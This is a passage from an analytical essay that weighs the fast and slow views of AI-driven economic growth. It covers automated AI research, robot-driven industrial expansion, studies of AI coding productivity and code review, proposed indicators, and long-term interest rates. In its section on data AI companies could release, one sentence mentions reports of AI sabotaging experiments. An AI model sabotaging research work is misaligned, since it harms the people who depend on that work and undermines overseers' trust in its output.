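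Erdil and Barnett answer that AI research also requires planning over long periods and skilled use of computers, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably stop a software-only acceleration. They add that programmers and toolmakers have already automated parts of research without causing an explosion in scientific progress. Their critics reply that research still depended on human scientists, who take decades to train, can concentrate for only a few hours a day and can hold only a few things in mind at once. They conclude that past tools are a poor guide to what would happen if AI replaced the scientists too.

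Events since 2025 support the critics' view of AI research. Anthropic estimates that AI has already taken over part of its AI research, while most firms elsewhere report no effect on productivity. But this is only weak evidence about biology or chemistry, where people still do the physical work. Laboratory research could be one of the last jobs AI takes over, even if AI research is one of the first.

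Governments might also put research first to gain power rather than to raise output. Better chips, cyber weapons or drones could give a country more power than a cheaper insurance industry would. But wars consume huge quantities of equipment, so production matters for power too. If a country's automated industry doubled every year, a two-year head start would give it four times the output of a rival growing at the same rate.

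### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to come first and physical production to follow. They argue that AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in ten. They assume that total factor productivity (TFP) has grown by 1.25% a year in recent decades. At that rate, a century of progress makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive. Fitting that into a decade would require TFP growth of about 13% a year.

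The law of motion for ideas that some researchers apply to AI software can also be applied to the whole economy, using λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. The returns to research, r, are then only about 0.3, far too low for technology to keep accelerating by itself. The extra research effort needed to sustain acceleration has to come from AI.

Making progress ten times as fast takes 21.5 times as much research effort (10 to the power 1/0.75), because researchers duplicate one another's work. To sustain that pace, effort must then grow by about 40% a year, because ideas get harder to find. Over a decade, effort has to rise about 600-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000, then raise it to 10,000 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

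Their conservative scenario starts when AI can match the combined thinking of all human researchers. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or almost ten-million-fold in ten years. This requires no self-sustaining acceleration in AI software, so someone could reject premise 2 and still accept the forecast. But the scenario is less conservative than it looks, because efficiency would have to improve 2.5-fold every year for the whole decade, and the hardware for running AI would have to double every year, a 1,000-fold increase in total. If the hardware stopped growing, efficiency gains alone would still raise research effort about 9,500-fold, roughly the amount they say they need.

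The larger doubt is whether MacAskill and Moorhouse's model allows enough for physical work. In one version, thinking makes up 70% of research and physical inputs 30%, and extra thinking can always compensate for a shortage of equipment. If the two instead combined as a weighted harmonic mean, unlimited thinking with fixed equipment would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold. Progress would be about 2.5 times as fast, so a decade would bring at most 25 years' worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is no longer clear if additional researchers quickly run out of useful things to do while they wait for experiments.

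They give several reasons to expect equipment to hold research back less than this. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some tests with simulations. People could move from desk jobs into laboratories, and robots could join them later. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could happen even if medicine made no progress.

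This last point is weaker as an argument about the economy, because an enormous advance in mathematics could raise the average rate of technological progress without making houses or food much cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that fast productivity growth can shrink a sector's share of the economy, and they treat expanding physical production as a separate step.

### Robots that build robots

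Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, studies how AI progress could spread from software to the physical world. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or increases the number of chips. In the third, robots mine materials and build chip factories, and the new chips train AI that designs better robots. One critic of Erdil and Barnett notes that their article leaves out the chip-design loop, though the third loop is close to what Erdil and Barnett expect.

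Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar extend the idea to all of industry in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Once robots can do nearly all physical work, factories can make the robots and machines that build more factories. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three stages. At first, AI directs human workers. Robots and factories then reproduce without human labour, doubling about once a year with current technology. Finally, manufacturing becomes atomically precise, with machines building things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill argue that industry could eventually double every week.

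Doubling times shorten partly because manufacturers learn from experience. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in total production would make them about 97.5% cheaper. Replying to a reader, Davidson and Hadshar's side suggested that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each unit produced. Industry would then reach a given doubling time with a tenth as many robots.

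Damon Binder, a physicist and researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tests the yearly doubling more thoroughly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Steelmaking, for instance, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and machinery needs steel. Assuming that robots and AI do all the work, he calculates how fast this network of industries could reproduce itself with 2017 methods, and finds that physical output could double roughly every year.

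Today's economy grows far more slowly than an automated one could, because people consume about four fifths of what they produce and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could staff new factories, investing far more would be profitable. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

He assumes no new research after AI and robots become capable enough. His result therefore supports Erdil and Barnett's claim that automated labour could drive growth without many new inventions, even if AI research had made the robots possible. He doesn't give a GDP growth rate because prices would change too much for the usual calculation to be meaningful.

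### Construction, materials and energy

To grow this fast, an economy would first have to shift production from consumer goods to machinery. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this shift and uses energy output as the best single measure of progress. In its model, if factories ran around the clock, the economy invested half its output and new capital took six months to become useful, energy output would double in 4.3 years and double again in the next 2.3.

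Critics can reasonably question the six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for power stations and high-tech factories at one to three years, although Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in less than one. In their example, automated factories need two years to copy themselves and devote three quarters of their capacity to doing this, so the number of factories doubles every two and a half years. Permits could add more time. Binder expects competition between countries to weaken such barriers, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, but this is a political forecast that the production tables can't support.

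Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how quickly manufacturers could increase production of humanoid robots without using robots to build them. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Existing suppliers make enough precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, for about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. Even 10 million robots working day and night would replace only about 42 million full-time workers, or 2% of a manual workforce of two billion. Robots would therefore take over physical work slowly at first, even if the pace increased later.

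Some critics expect land and raw materials to become so expensive that the doubling times are irrelevant. Defenders reply that their estimates already include the equipment needed for mining. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder allows for worse ores, which might require two to three times as much equipment per tonne of copper, and finds only a small effect on growth. Oil is a more serious problem because a fourfold expansion with today's methods would use up most of the remaining supply.

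Advanced chips might also run short. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that chipmaking is so complex and has such long lead times that extra spending might not expand it quickly. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he acknowledged that he hadn't studied the problem in detail. The objection is still unresolved, because if the robots can't work without chips, a shortage could hold back production even though chips are a small share of the cost.

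Energy limits growth most in Binder's calculations. If solar or nuclear power at today's costs replaced fossil fuels, the economy would take closer to two years than one to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* considers lighter solar panels that would last only a year but would generate as much energy within days as was used to make them. With these panels, power generation could double in weeks. But the design needs a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and complex machines such as chips and robots might take longer to reproduce. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* gave the example of fruit flies, which can double their mass in a few days. This shows that fast growth is physically possible, but an economy also has to build a power grid.

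Continued growth also requires a reason to keep building. One critic asks who would buy all the products if people remain in control. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a rich American would take more than ten times today's output, which would provide enough demand for about the first three doublings. Beyond that, his defenders suggest that an arms race or an ambitious ideology could keep production growing, though few people would consider that an ordinary economic boom.

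All these forecasts assume nearly complete automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, freed workers could move into those tasks and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. But some of those tasks may need skills that few people have. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth could be right if full automation never happens.

### What would happen first

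The order in which AI takes over jobs affects how much warning people would have.

| | Ordinary work first | AI research first |
|---|---|---|
| Early job losses | Offices, shops and other common workplaces | AI companies' own research staff |
| Productivity statistics | Rise before most sciences speed up | Change little while AI improves rapidly |
| Physical industry | Expands as automation spreads | Booms once AI can run robots well |
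| Public reaction | Builds over years of visible disruption | May come after AI is already very powerful |

Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of disruptive automation before AI transforms science. In that case, voters and politicians would know what AI could do long before growth became explosive. If AI research were automated first, the economy might look ordinary while a few companies built far more capable systems. This can happen in models that separate the research loop from output.

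Even then, abundance would take time to reach most people. The first sign of an industrial explosion could be a shortage of electricians, because Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and builders at first. That competition would raise the prices of physical goods, and factories might hire more people.

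## Software as a test case: from code written to products used

If AI can quickly turn ideas into widely used products in any industry, it should be able to in software. AI is already good at writing code, and developers can often test a change within minutes. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, users can download it the same day, and few programs need a regulator's approval.

Software can therefore provide stronger evidence against the fast view than for it. If AI produces far more code but people get only slightly more useful software, we should expect even larger gaps in fields where testing and building are slow. If useful software keeps pace with code, that supports the fast view only a little, because a new drug would still need trials and a new cement process a plant.

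Code passes through several stages before it reaches users. A developer saves work in small batches called commits, then bundles the commits into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before accepting ("merging") it. From time to time the project publishes a release, a numbered version that people can download.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

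That result describes the tools of early 2025, and METR has since run a follow-up trial. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (Dubach) reports that it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with the missing work, so the trial is likely to understate its benefit. METR, quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, says that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its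 data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute for such trials. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) examined more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised code output by only 3.6%. Most of the AI's code presumably replaced code that people would have written themselves. The same caution applies to AI companies' reports that AI writes most of their code.

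### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They used Microsoft's internal records and public traces of AI use to work out when each developer adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

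The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and return a finished pull request. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
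| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable | 1.3 |

Commits rose by about 180% in total and releases by 30%. These totals add the effects on developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to those on a different group who adopted agents in 2025. Some of the rise in commits may also come from people trying new tools when they are busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, were still making 23% more commits months later, though this is far less than the 109% increase for supervised agents.

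The release figure is less certain than the commit figure. It covers only developers who had published a release in the eleven weeks before they adopted AI, and only about one in six adopters of Anthropic's Claude Code had done so. It leaves out anyone who published a first program thanks to AI, so the true rise could be larger. The effect also varies by tool, with releases rising by 29% among Claude Code adopters but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex.

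Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with the weak-link formula from growth models. At each stage, people combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort, such as checking and deciding what to include. The autocomplete figures fit best with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. If the output of one stage is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by:

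(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With unlimited code, A is infinite and the number of files rises by 59%. Applying the formula four more times gives a rise in releases of only about 9%. Autocomplete's threefold increase in code is enough for nearly all of that rise. If the formula is right, producing even more code would barely affect releases, and agents have achieved more only because they also help with later stages.

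Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. It uses the same two numbers at every stage and leaves out the possibility that developers who spend less time typing will spend more time reviewing. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the pattern than for forecasting.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so conditions were unusually favourable.

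The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. The company's measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold. He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI. When they compared developers with colleagues in the same month, AI accounted for a 1.46-fold rise at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows as people use AI more.

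Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features rose faster than the number of routine changes. AI helped much more in newer parts of the company's code (a 44% gain) than in parts dating from before 2022, where the 12% gain could be due to chance.

Human reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra work by approving changes without comment.

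The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence that quality held up. But many defects don't lead to reversals, and problems in hard-to-maintain code may take years to appear. The study also doesn't show whether the extra features were useful to customers.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

Reviewers have good reason to check AI-written code carefully. AI companies often report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI tries to fix real problems in open-source projects and automated tests check the results. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and three colleagues asked four maintainers of such projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

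The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that passed the tests. They rejected code that was badly written, broke other parts of the program, or didn't solve the problem.

Tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that this can happen when a test is written for one particular fix and the code uses a different one. But METR's maintainers looked at 27 problems where AI code had failed the tests and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

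The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the AI couldn't revise its work after criticism, which a human developer normally can. METR therefore doesn't claim that AI can't write acceptable code. But the result shows why more code may not mean more progress. If AI doubles the number of proposed changes but maintainers accept half as large a share of them, the number of accepted changes stays the same and the maintainers have twice as much to read.

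### The port of Bun

The July 2026 port of Bun, a tool for running programs written in JavaScript, is an example of a large and rapid gain. A port rewrites an existing program in another language or for another system without changing its behaviour. Ports suit AI unusually well because the old version shows exactly what the new one should do, and existing tests can compare the two. The program also already has users, so nobody has to decide what to build or persuade people to try it.

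The Bun port is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI could bring new products into use. It is better evidence about whether AI could replace the old computer systems that often delay its adoption. He et al. found little gain when developers used AI to add to old code, but a company that could rewrite the code cheaply might not need to keep it. For many companies, this would be harder than porting Bun, because their old systems have few tests and nobody remembers why they work as they do.

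### From releases to users and revenue

Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four online stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps a month fell to about 42,000 after a long decline, then recovered to about 60,000. The rate of new products on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

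Total use of new software did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google and Chrome) that each month's new products received in their first three months. These totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google and continued to fall for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

They conclude that the extra apps haven't even helped people find software that suits them better, but the figures don't establish this. The share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, so the number of such apps still rose if the total grew by more than half. For example, if the number of new apps rose from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the number reaching ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. More apps would then be finding small audiences, even though total use was flat.

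None of these studies measures revenue from the extra software. Revenue would be hard to interpret anyway, since many apps are free and one company's sales may come at a rival's expense. Competition could also force companies to give customers more software for the same price.

In April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, up from $42 the previous July. If AI caused the whole increase in pull requests, each additional one cost about $37 in AI fees. That is small compared with a developer's wages, so the price of AI probably doesn't limit the company's output.

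### Why the gains shrink

Human review explains much of the shrinkage before release. The evidence from He and colleagues is especially direct, because the share of pull requests that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21% as the total number of pull requests tripled. But review doesn't limit everyone. *On Autopilot* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people write with AI close without any explicit review. Companies can also have AI review code, as the company studied by He and colleagues did. If AI reviewers are good enough, this bottleneck could shrink quickly.

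Limited demand fits the app store figures. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones, so a new app often has to take users from an old one. Limited demand can't easily explain why commits rise so much more than pull requests, since users see neither.

AI may also lead people to write software that was previously not worth the effort. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. If the extra projects are mostly hobbies and experiments, many will probably have no users beyond their makers. Such projects can still be valuable to the people who made them, but they add little to economic output.

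The measures are poor. A team that releases software on the first of every month will show no increase in its release count, however much it adds to each release. The app stores don't include software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses. The company that doubled its pull requests sells to businesses, so the store figures wouldn't reflect even a large benefit to its customers.

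Finally, effects have had little time to appear. Agents came into wide use only in 2025, and Demirer and colleagues followed developers for 30 weeks. In their data, commits jumped immediately after adoption, while releases rose gradually. In a study by He and colleagues, developers needed about nine months of using AI to double their output.

The length of the wait depends partly on why AI's effect grows. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth to better models, because the output of early Claude Code users rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In another study, He and colleagues found that output rises with a developer's accumulated use of AI, but they couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. If better models are the main cause, new users could benefit almost immediately, but if practice is, each new group will need months to catch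 up.

The explanations lead to different predictions for the next two years.

| Explanation | Releases by late 2028 | Use of new software by late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Catch up with code where AI takes over review, but lag elsewhere | Grows along with releases |
| Limited demand | Rise until developers stop finding users | Total stays flat as users switch between products |
| Low-value projects | Keep rising quickly | Most new products have almost no users |
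| Poor measures | May change little | Store figures stay flat while business software improves or gets cheaper |
| Too little time | Move closer to the growth in code | Rises, including for products launched in 2025 and 2026 |

More than one explanation is probably right. Review best explains the losses between writing code and releasing it, while limited demand and low-value projects better explain the flat use of new apps. Poor measurement could account for some of the gap at both stages.

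These causes would not affect other fields equally. People want a cure for dementia much more than another phone app, so weak demand for apps is poor evidence about medicine. The need to check work applies more widely, and a clinical trial takes far longer than a code review. The gap between code and releases should therefore worry supporters of the fast view more than the flat download figures, especially if it persists in measures that count what each release contains.

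## Which measurements would tell the two views apart

An observation helps distinguish the fast view from the slow view only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Two cases illustrate this, both starting with a probability of 50% for each view.

Flat economic growth this year would be only weak evidence for the slow view. Someone who holds the fast view might have given it a 90% chance, since the boom needn't start yet, and someone who holds the slow view might have given it 98%. If the two views start out equally likely, by Bayes' rule the probability of the slow view rises only to 52% (98 ÷ (98 + 90)). Drug development times would be more informative. The chance that the time needed to develop a drug halves by 2030 might be 40% on the fast view and 5% on the slow view. If that happens, the probability of the fast view rises from 50% to 89% (40 ÷ (40 + 5)). If it doesn't,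 the probability of the slow view rises from 50% to 61% (95 ÷ (95 + 60)).

Flat growth becomes stronger evidence for the slow view as time passes. If someone on the fast view gives flat growth in 2033 only a 30% chance, and someone on the slow view gives it 95%, flat growth that year would raise the probability of the slow view from 50% to 76%. But this works only if people state their probabilities in advance, because otherwise someone could move the predicted boom back by a year every year and never have to change their mind.

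Recent AI progress has been this kind of weak evidence. Epoch AI checked how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Those who expected very advanced AI by 2030 and those who expected it later disagreed about the coming decades, but their forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The two views differ most once ideas have become plentiful. If AI has produced few useful ideas outside its own field, both sides should expect flat productivity. We can fairly test premises 4 and 5 in a field only after premise 3 has come true there, which may happen years earlier in software than in medicine.

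### An indicator for each premise

Neither side has published a full set of dated predictions, so the ones in this table are illustrative.

| Premise | Indicator | Fast view | Slow view | Latest reading | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI takes over AI research | Share of AI research that AI does under light supervision | Over 90% by 2029 | Probably lower, but the view allows any figure | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | The company rates itself |
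| 2. AI progress accelerates | Research productivity gained per ECI point | Above about 15% by 2028 | Probably lower, but the view allows any figure | About 9%, on generous assumptions | Staff overestimate their own gains |
| 3. AI makes discoveries in other fields | Verified discoveries a year in laboratory sciences | Ten times today's number by 2031 | Less than double by 2031, but the view allows more | No agreed count | Old results that look new |
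| 4. Discoveries soon become technologies | Time from discovery to first sale, for drugs | Half of today's by 2030 | Down by less than a fifth by 2030 | Median of 10 years for clinical development alone, 2025 | A shift towards drugs that are easier to test |
| 4. Discoveries soon become technologies | Growth of products relative to growth of ideas | Products catch up by 2030 | The gap stays or widens | Software releases up 30%, commits up 180% | Larger releases, trivial ideas |
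| 5. Technologies transform output | TFP growth | Above 3% a year by 2033 | Below 1.5% a year in 2033 | No 2026 figure yet; US labour productivity up 2.1% in a year | Economic booms, revised data |
| 5. Technologies transform output | Investment in factories and robots | Doubles every two or three years by 2032 | Grows roughly with the economy | About 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025 | Spending on data centres |

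The indicators for premises 1 to 3 can count more heavily against the fast view than against the slow view. The fast view loses its main argument if AI never speeds up AI research much. If AI does speed it up, people who hold the slow view can reply that they were talking about testing, building and adoption. Drug development times, products per idea, total factor productivity and investment are better tests of the two views, because the slow view implies small changes in all of them.

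Fast AI progress is weak evidence for premise 2. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can exist before acceleration is visible. Suppose one laboratory improves its models by 10% every round because it keeps hiring and buying chips. Another improves its models by only 2% in the first round, but each gain is 10% larger than the last. The second laboratory has the self-amplifying loop, yet it makes slower progress for the first 17 rounds. To spot the difference early, researchers would have to measure the feedback itself, how well improvements carry over into the next model, how long each round takes, and how quickly research gets harder.

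Most drugs that regulators approve in 2030 will have entered human trials in about 2020, so their average development time can't reveal a recent speed-up. Researchers could instead add up how long drugs currently spend in each stage, including the gaps between trials. If Phase II trials became a year shorter in 2028, this total would fall by a year at once. Demographers calculate life expectancy in a similar way, from this year's death rates at each age.

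The most useful number for relating ideas to products is an elasticity, the percentage increase in products that accompanies a 1% increase in ideas. In the software data, it is only about 0.25 if commits stand in for ideas and releases for products. At that rate, ten times as many ideas would bring 1.8 times as many products. An elasticity that rose towards 1 over several years would support the fast view, especially in a field where products are physical.

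Investment should give the earliest evidence on premise 5, because companies must order factories and robots before they can produce anything with them. The investment figures should exclude data centres, since a boom there shows only that investors expect AI to make money. Politics can also affect the figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. People who hold the slow view wouldn't treat such cancellations as a confounder, since they expect institutions to slow change.

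### Data that AI companies could release

AI companies hold most of the missing data on premises 1 and 2. In a research note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say the most uncertain link in the loop is how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress. The full paper, which they wrote with seven other economists, includes a list of requests to AI companies. They could publish:

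- the computing power they have used to train each model since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving
- their research staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers
- their spending on experiments
- their spending on running AI as a researcher
- their total research budget, with an index of the prices they pay

The estimate of the returns to research, r, depends on how much is spent on AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that spending. They estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending. Suppose efficiency, staff and experiments all triple in a year while the computing power for AI researchers grows 100-fold. If AI researchers take 1% of the budget, total effort grows 3.1-fold and r is 0.97. If they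 take 10%, effort grows 4.3-fold and r is 0.76. The productivity gain needed from each ECI point would then rise from about 16% to about 20%.

Even perfect data wouldn't make this calculation exact, because the formula assumes that algorithmic efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. The formula could be most misleading during a surge in that growth, which is what people want to detect. Cunningham and colleagues list a method for such periods as future work.

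A price index is hard to produce because computing power gets cheaper quickly while researchers' wages don't, so no standard index fits. Companies would have to build their own, and outsiders would need enough detail to check it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how companies use AI in research and how well people oversee it. One uses software to record how researchers spend their day. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation, and harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. Companies could also report how much of their research budget they spend on computing power rather than staff.

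The number of researchers is of limited use because both a rise and a fall would fit premise 1. Companies may need fewer researchers as AI does more of the work, but until AI can do everything, researchers may also become more valuable because the tasks left to them delay the rest. A fall could also come from a funding shortage.

Companies have reasons to keep some of these figures private. A breakdown of research spending could reveal a company's strategy, and reports of AI sabotaging experiments could frighten its customers. Independent researchers can already estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. For sensitive figures, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. In their September paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues go further and want policymakers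 to consider making such reports compulsory. They point out that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must measure.

AI companies can't supply most of the data on premises 3 to 5. Drug regulators know when trials started and finished, and statistical agencies already survey investment. The largest gap is the lack of a count of verified discoveries. Research funders could fill it by paying experts to check a random sample of AI-assisted discoveries each year for errors, novelty and practical use. A sample of 200 would estimate the share that pass to within about 7 percentage points. Sampling would be far cheaper than checking every claim, and a company couldn't improve the result by choosing which successes to publish.

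### Trials that randomise AI or computing power

Companies that adopt better AI often hire better people and buy more chips at the same time. Randomised trials can separate these effects.

Cunningham and colleagues want a trial that measures how much researchers' productivity rises when they get a more capable model. A company could randomly give some of its researchers a new model and the rest its predecessor. In METR's follow-up trial, many developers refused to work without AI. Comparing two models would help with this problem, since people may accept an older model more readily than none.

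But a comparison between neighbouring models would need a very large trial. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so the trial would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain. METR's first trial of AI coding tools covered 246 tasks and had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A similar trial would need 36 times as many tasks, or nearly 9,000, to cut that margin to 3 points. If the models were five ECI points apart, the competing predictions would be gains of 54% and 101%, which a much smaller trial could distinguish.

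The trial would also have to measure research progress, not only how fast people finish tasks, because faster workers might still wait just as long for experiments.

To find out whether chips are the bottleneck, a company could randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled their researchers, their computing power, or both. Suppose managers said that doubling both would double progress. If they thought doubling researchers alone would add 10%, a shortage of chips would probably stall the loop. If they said 80%, acceleration on fixed hardware would be much more plausible. Such a survey would cost almost nothing, though managers may guess badly.

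Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose comparing people working alone, AI working alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Full automation would be closer if AI alone did best. If mixed teams did best, people would still be contributing, though the organisers would have to record whether they were catching AI's mistakes or just doing part of the work. The result would depend on the choice of tasks and the skill of the people.

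Research funders could run a similar trial for premise 3. They could hold one lottery among biology and chemistry laboratories for access to the best AI, and another for time in an automated laboratory. If AI access alone led to many more verified discoveries, physical work would be less of a bottleneck than Benjamin Jones's model implies. If only the laboratories that won both lotteries gained much, that would support the slow view's account of experiments. Such trials could produce results within two or three years, long before any effect on GDP.

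### Long-term interest rates

Economists have looked for evidence of what investors expect from AI, because investors have money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that asset prices can help forecast when transformative AI will arrive. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract lenders.

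In the standard model of saving, the real interest rate is roughly:

impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth in consumption per person

θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mixture of lean and rich years. Suppose impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. Growth of 2% then gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. If investors expect ten more years of 2% growth followed by twenty years of 10% growth, the average rate over the thirty years is about 8%. Long-term rates should therefore rise well before the boom begins.

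In a 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. The test needs repeating with current rates.

Low interest rates are only modest evidence against the fast view, because they reflect what investors believe, and investors have no experience of anything similar. If the probability of low rates were 60% under the fast view, because markets might miss what was coming, and 80% under the slow view, then observing low rates would raise the probability of the slow view from 50% to 57%.

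High rates would be ambiguous as well, because they could mean that investors expected extinction instead of growth. They could also come from government borrowing, heavy investment in data centres or inflation that investors hadn't yet allowed for. According to Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, economists in November 2026 expected the US Federal Reserve to raise its short-term rate in December, while prices were rising because of the war with Iran. A test of AI expectations has to use long-term, inflation-adjusted rates to filter out news like this.

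*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a shift of income from workers to the people who control AI, in which each household's share depends on its wealth when AI arrives. Households compete to build up that wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially. If the model is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but high rates would be weaker evidence of how much growth they expect.

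Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, and that AI might make new products possible without giving people more of what they already buy. Someone who expects a cure for ageing in 2040 may save more now to pay for it, which would push interest rates down. The link between growth and interest rates is therefore weaker if AI's main benefits are things that don't yet exist.

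### What forecasters expect

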